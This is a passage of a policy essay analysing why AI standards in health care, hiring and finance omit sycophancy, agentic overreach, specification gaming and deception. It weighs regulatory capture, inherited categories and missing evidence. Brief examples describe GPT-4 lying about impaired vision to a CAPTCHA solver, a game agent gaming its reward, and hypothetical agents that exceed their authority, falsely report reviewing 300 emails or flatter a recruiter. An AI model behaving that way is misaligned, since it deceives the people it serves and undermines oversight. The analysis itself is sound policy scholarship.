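The fact that a rule matches what industry wanted is also not enough to show capture. Carpenter (2013) points out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that the interests of industry and the public may coincide. Short guidance for hospitals suits vendors, but it also suits a 50-bed hospital, and perhaps its patients if the hospital would have ignored anything longer.

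Carpenter suggests comparing a policy with the intent of the statute behind it, and treats capture as ranging from weak to strong. The hospital guidance has no underlying statute, but New York's hiring rules do. The city's law covers tools that "substantially assist" a decision, and the department interpreted those words narrowly, which suited employers. That interpretation is a better candidate for weak capture than the audit's omissions, because the council had chosen bias as the audit's subject before the department wrote its rules.

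### How a subject stays off the agenda

An omission is harder to study than a decision. Political theorists distinguish three "faces" of power: winning an open dispute, keeping an issue off the agenda, and shaping what people want so that no dispute arises. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023) uses this distinction to build a cultural account of capture.

A vendor that doesn't want hospitals to test for sycophancy could argue against the test in a meeting, or persuade the convening body to hold the meeting about privacy instead. It might not need to do either if everyone present already thinks of AI risk as bias and privacy, partly because vendors have talked about little else for years. Nobody would then have to object, so the minutes would look the same as if the participants had never heard of sycophancy.

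Some industry influence is documented. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research from Wendy Li Featured in New York Times Op-Ed* (2023) describes emails in which US trade negotiators and lobbyists for Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Amazon exchanged suggested wording for digital trade policy in the agreement with Mexico and Canada. The published accounts of the hospital guidance and the Treasury-backed finance framework include nothing comparable.

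The best time to block an unwanted item is probably before a draft appears. *Ex Parte* (2014), a study of US rulemaking, sets out this theory and distinguishes lobbying that adds items to an agency's agenda from lobbying that removes them. If firms succeeded in removing an item, a later count of public comments would not reveal their lobbying.

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 expert interviews on how AI companies influence US policy. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. One interviewee described companies hosting workshops that framed which harms from AI were most important. Others said companies preferred rules on particular uses of AI to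 rules on general-purpose models.

Sector standards are rules on particular uses. A developer that prefers such rules would be content with hospital guidance that expressly doesn't direct developers. That gives the developer a motive to seek such guidance, but the interviews don't show that any developer did so in health care. Most interviewees didn't think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about its influence. The counts also measure how many experts considered a channel of influence important, not how often it changed a text.

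There is less evidence about private standard-setting. One interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that companies might be deliberately slowing the work of AI standards bodies. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including industry consortia that set practices without other affected groups. The finance framework might fit that description, since the published accounts mention no consumer group or trade union. But that category describes a way capture could happen, and showing that it did would still take evidence of harm.

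Birhane and colleagues looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. The results therefore depended heavily on the choice of articles, which supports the researchers' statement that the study doesn't measure the extent of capture.

### Does industry get what it asks for?

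Studies of US federal rules give the capture account its strongest statistical support. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with the final text of more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the content, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 rules that had gone through White House review. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

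One theory is that businesses get their way by supplying technical information that regulators can't match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this theory in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments about AI submitted to 40 federal consultations. Comments from universities, government, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length.

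Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry overwhelm regulators with information. That conclusion is fair but narrow, because the study doesn't cover private meetings or measure whether a comment changed anything. A bank may also know a great deal about how its agents behave without having a paper to cite.

These studies make business influence on sector standards plausible, but they cover American federal rules, which have legal force. Most of the health and finance documents are voluntary, so firms have less reason to fight over their contents.

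### Finance is the hard case

FINRA and the FSB both name agentic overreach and specification gaming, even though finance is where industry capture should be easiest to find. The legal scholar Baxter wrote that if any field gives the appearance of massive industry capture, it is financial regulation, although he considered the reality more nuanced. FINRA is a private body whose members are the brokerage firms it oversees, and businesses and their associations sent most of the responses to the FSB.

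A defender of the capture account could reply that naming a risk barely burdens firms when nobody has to test for it. GFMA (2026) largely fits this reply. It accepts that agents bring distinct risks, including autonomous action and expanded access to systems, but asks for lists of controls to be "illustrative and optional". On this view, firms concentrate on contesting obligations and leave supervisors to decide how risks are described.

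The reply explains why finance names failures without requiring tests, but not why health names none. The hospital guidance is voluntary too, so a sentence on sycophancy or overreach would have imposed just as little burden. If naming failures imposes little burden in both sectors, that burden can't account for the difference between them.

Who drafted the text may matter more. Staff at FINRA and the FSB wrote their documents, whereas the hospital guidance came from an accreditor and a coalition that includes technology companies. Supervisors may add risks that firms wouldn't volunteer. But public bodies don't reliably list these failures. Legislators and regulators wrote the hiring laws, which name none of the four, and NIST, a government agency, deleted two failures that its own draft had named.

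The finance framework with 230 control objectives would allow a better test of the capture account, because an industry coalition co-wrote it. If its objectives leave out overreach and reward hacking, the account gains support, since the law and the technology are the same as for FINRA. If they include both, the account loses its most promising case. Comparing documents within one sector also removes many of the differences that make hospitals hard to compare with banks. The framework was not among the documents coded, so this comparison has not yet been made.

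"Industry" also covers organisations with opposing interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of many established groups, including health care and financial services. Such groups might welcome a long list of AI failures. Even a bank that is keen on AI could benefit from a standard that names a risk, because the bank could then ask its vendor about that specific risk. GFMA complains that the few companies supplying most language models don't share their testing methods or validation data, and that a bank may lack the bargaining power to demand contract terms.

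If vendors had to pay for a sycophancy test, it would save hospitals some trouble at the vendors' expense. We would therefore expect a standard captured by vendors to omit the test, while one captured by deployers such as hospitals might include it. Both groups belong to CHAI, so we can't clearly predict from industry participation how a standard would treat sycophancy until someone specifies who would pay for the test.

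### Existing law and older categories

Discrimination dominates every list of AI risks in employment because it was illegal long before employers used AI. The simple capture account wrongly predicts that it would be left out. If employers could choose which risk to omit, they would surely start with discrimination, since claims are expensive and New York's audit obliges employers to publish figures that rejected applicants could use against them.

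*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work in companies, describes how legal and financial liability in areas such as privacy and civil rights can turn "nice to have" practices into "must haves". An employer's lawyer can explain what a biased tool might cost in court, but would find it much harder to estimate the cost of a tool that agrees with recruiters.

Existing law could also explain part of the finance list. Rules older than AI prohibit brokers from trading without a client's authority, so an agent that does this is an obvious risk to warn about. Existing law explains the health guidance less well. Federal privacy rules limit many uses of patient data to the minimum necessary, and a billing agent that read more of a record than it needed could break them. The hospital guidance still doesn't describe an agent that misuses access the hospital gave it.

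The law mostly defines harms, and the four failures are causes of harm. The hospital list includes "unsafe care" but not sycophancy, which can cause it. A body that lists every harm a court would recognise can therefore still miss the behaviour that someone would need to test.

Inherited categories better explain the omissions in health, since the hospital guidance shares most of its headings with NIST's 2023 framework, which names none of the four failures. Vocabulary also passes from one finance document to another. GFMA urged the FSB to align its glossary with widely used texts, and cited the AI Lexicon published alongside the finance framework as an example. If the Lexicon lacks a term for sycophancy, a glossary aligned with it will probably lack one too.

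FINRA seems to be the exception, since NIST's list didn't include agents that exceed their authority. But finance may simply have inherited more useful categories. Brokerages have long supervised employees who can exceed their authority or chase a bonus at a client's expense, and an AI agent can do both. This would explain why finance standards include overreach and specification gaming but not sycophancy, which looks like good service in an employee.

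The idea was formed after the fact and doesn't fit every case. FINRA doesn't name the failure of an agent that falsely reports having reviewed 300 emails, which should have been just as easy to recognise, since employees also lie to their supervisors and finance has many rules about false records.

### Two subjects in one legislature

Policymakers may also treat the four failures as a different subject. For a hearing in May 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee divided AI into two technologies. Automated decision systems are fairly simple tools whose predictions guide decisions about things like jobs or medical care, and the committee called their risks concrete and common. It described the risks of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, as "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic.

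Discrimination, the health-cost algorithm and the hiring tool that favoured bookshelves all appear in the first half of the committee's paper. The alignment failures appear in the second:

- Sycophancy comes under manipulation, as a way for chatbots to keep people engaged.
- Specification gaming comes under loss of control. A system learning a boat-racing video game found that it could score more by circling a harbour and crashing into other boats than by winning the race.
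- Deception comes under loss of control too. GPT-4 wanted a person to solve a puzzle designed to block bots, and when the person asked whether it was a bot, it claimed to have impaired vision.

California's bills followed the same division. AB 1018, introduced in 2025, concerned decision systems in areas such as employment and health care. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, concerned models that cost more than $100 million to train and harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Suppose an assistant summarises a job interview and plays down the candidate's strengths because the recruiter said he seemed weak. The assistant has produced no score and caused far less than $500 million in damage, so legislators working on either bill could reasonably have thought this failure belonged to the other.

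This division explains the employment rules well, because they grew out of concern about decision systems. It doesn't explain the hospital guidance, which covers generative tools but names none of the failures. In finance, the banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their model guidance, while FINRA gave them their own chapter and named two failures. The FSB, the federal practices for training agents and the private standard AIUC-1 also treat agents as a distinct subject, and all of them name overreach. Sycophancy has no comparable subject to fall under, perhaps because few people treat conversation as a separate source of risk.

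This split is not technically necessary. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which the committee itself summarises, groups bias, hallucination and loss of control together as malfunctions.

### Deployers, dates and measurement

The hospital guidance and the hiring documents name bias and leave out overreach. If sector documents left out only what developers must fix, they would do the reverse. Dividing the work between developers and deployers may be a reasonable argument for leaving sycophancy to developers, but it doesn't explain how these lists came about.

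Timing explains the omissions in the oldest texts. New York's council passed its law in 2021, before most of the research on sycophancy in language models, and could hardly have named the problem. But timing doesn't explain the omissions in the hospital guidance of September 2025, because the research had already reached a state legislature. The California committee had cited a 2023 paper on sycophancy four months before the guidance. CHAI's playbooks and the Joint Commission's certification came even later, after FINRA's list, and none of the failures appears in their published outlines.

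Policymakers seem to have access to early findings. In Tran and colleagues' sample, 41.9% of citations to research were to preprints, which hadn't yet been peer reviewed. This is some evidence against another version of the timing argument, that standards bodies wait for peer review, which lags behind AI research.

Measurability is the weakest explanation for the omissions. The paired test makes sycophancy one of the easiest of the four to measure, yet no sector document coded here names it. FINRA named badly designed reward functions without offering any way to measure them. Bias isn't naturally easy to measure either. The California committee quotes an estimate of about 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which conflict. New York could require a single ratio because federal agencies had settled on a rule of thumb in 1978. A standards body could settle on a measure of sycophancy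 in the same way if it decided that the failure mattered.

Measurement may still affect which risks remain in the final draft. NIST's generative AI profile may be an example. NIST limited it to risks with an existing evidence base, but gave no specific reason for cutting the two failures.

### Evidence that nobody has a reason to collect

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that would be useful but no institution has chosen to fund or carry out. This differs from the timing explanation because waiting a few years won't produce evidence that nobody is collecting.

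A good example is the share of doctors' questions that contain a mistaken opinion. A hospital that stores prompts could estimate it in an afternoon, but it would have to look for its own doctors' errors. The vendor might have the same prompts, but a high figure would make its product look worse. Academics who would like to publish the figure usually have neither the prompts nor permission to read them.

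Developers can also influence which studies exist. Birhane and colleagues cite work by Bak-Coleman and others that lists ways AI companies skew research, including publishing internal results selectively, funding academics and inhibiting independent studies. Experts in ten of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews named academia as an important channel for industry influence. Companies have this influence partly because universities often lack the computing power to study large models without a company's help.

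A lack of published evidence could keep a failure off a list without anyone lobbying the people who write it. A drafter looking for studies of sycophancy in working hospitals would find very few, and might conclude in good faith that the risk was unproven. This explanation fits health and employment but fits finance badly, because FINRA and the FSB named overreaching agents as a failure even though they had no published body of evidence on such agents in brokerages or banks.

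### Industry's case for taking part

Firms have a good argument for helping to draft standards, because they know how their systems work and will have to apply the result. GFMA gives an example from cybersecurity. Splitting a bank's network into many small zones can stop an intruder from moving around, but in a large bank it can also leave gaps in protection where legitimate traffic has to keep flowing, and cause incidents that disrupt services. A drafter who had never run such a network might not foresee these problems and might recommend the practice everywhere.

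AI raises similar problems. Each major model provider has its own guardrails and logs, so a bank that uses three providers may have to build three sets of controls. GFMA also points out that traditional data checks depend on access to training data, which most providers don't give. Banks couldn't comply with a standard that required those checks.

Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is desirable because regulators need the expertise. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the companies supplying the expertise are "not disinterested". One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled a congressional hearing at which former officials hired by a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful information with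 points that served the company.

Regardless of self-interest, operational knowledge is also limited to the failures people have noticed, and sycophancy is hard to notice. A committee made up entirely of honest practitioners could therefore write a list that includes overreach but omits sycophancy, much like FINRA's.

Industry participation would then have helped cause the omission even though industry had not captured the committee. Removing industry would not fix this, because the committee would lose knowledge of networks and vendors and gain none about sycophancy. The convening body could instead ask each hospital for 200 questions its doctors had typed and the problems its staff had noticed, then give the questions to someone who knows how to test for sycophancy.
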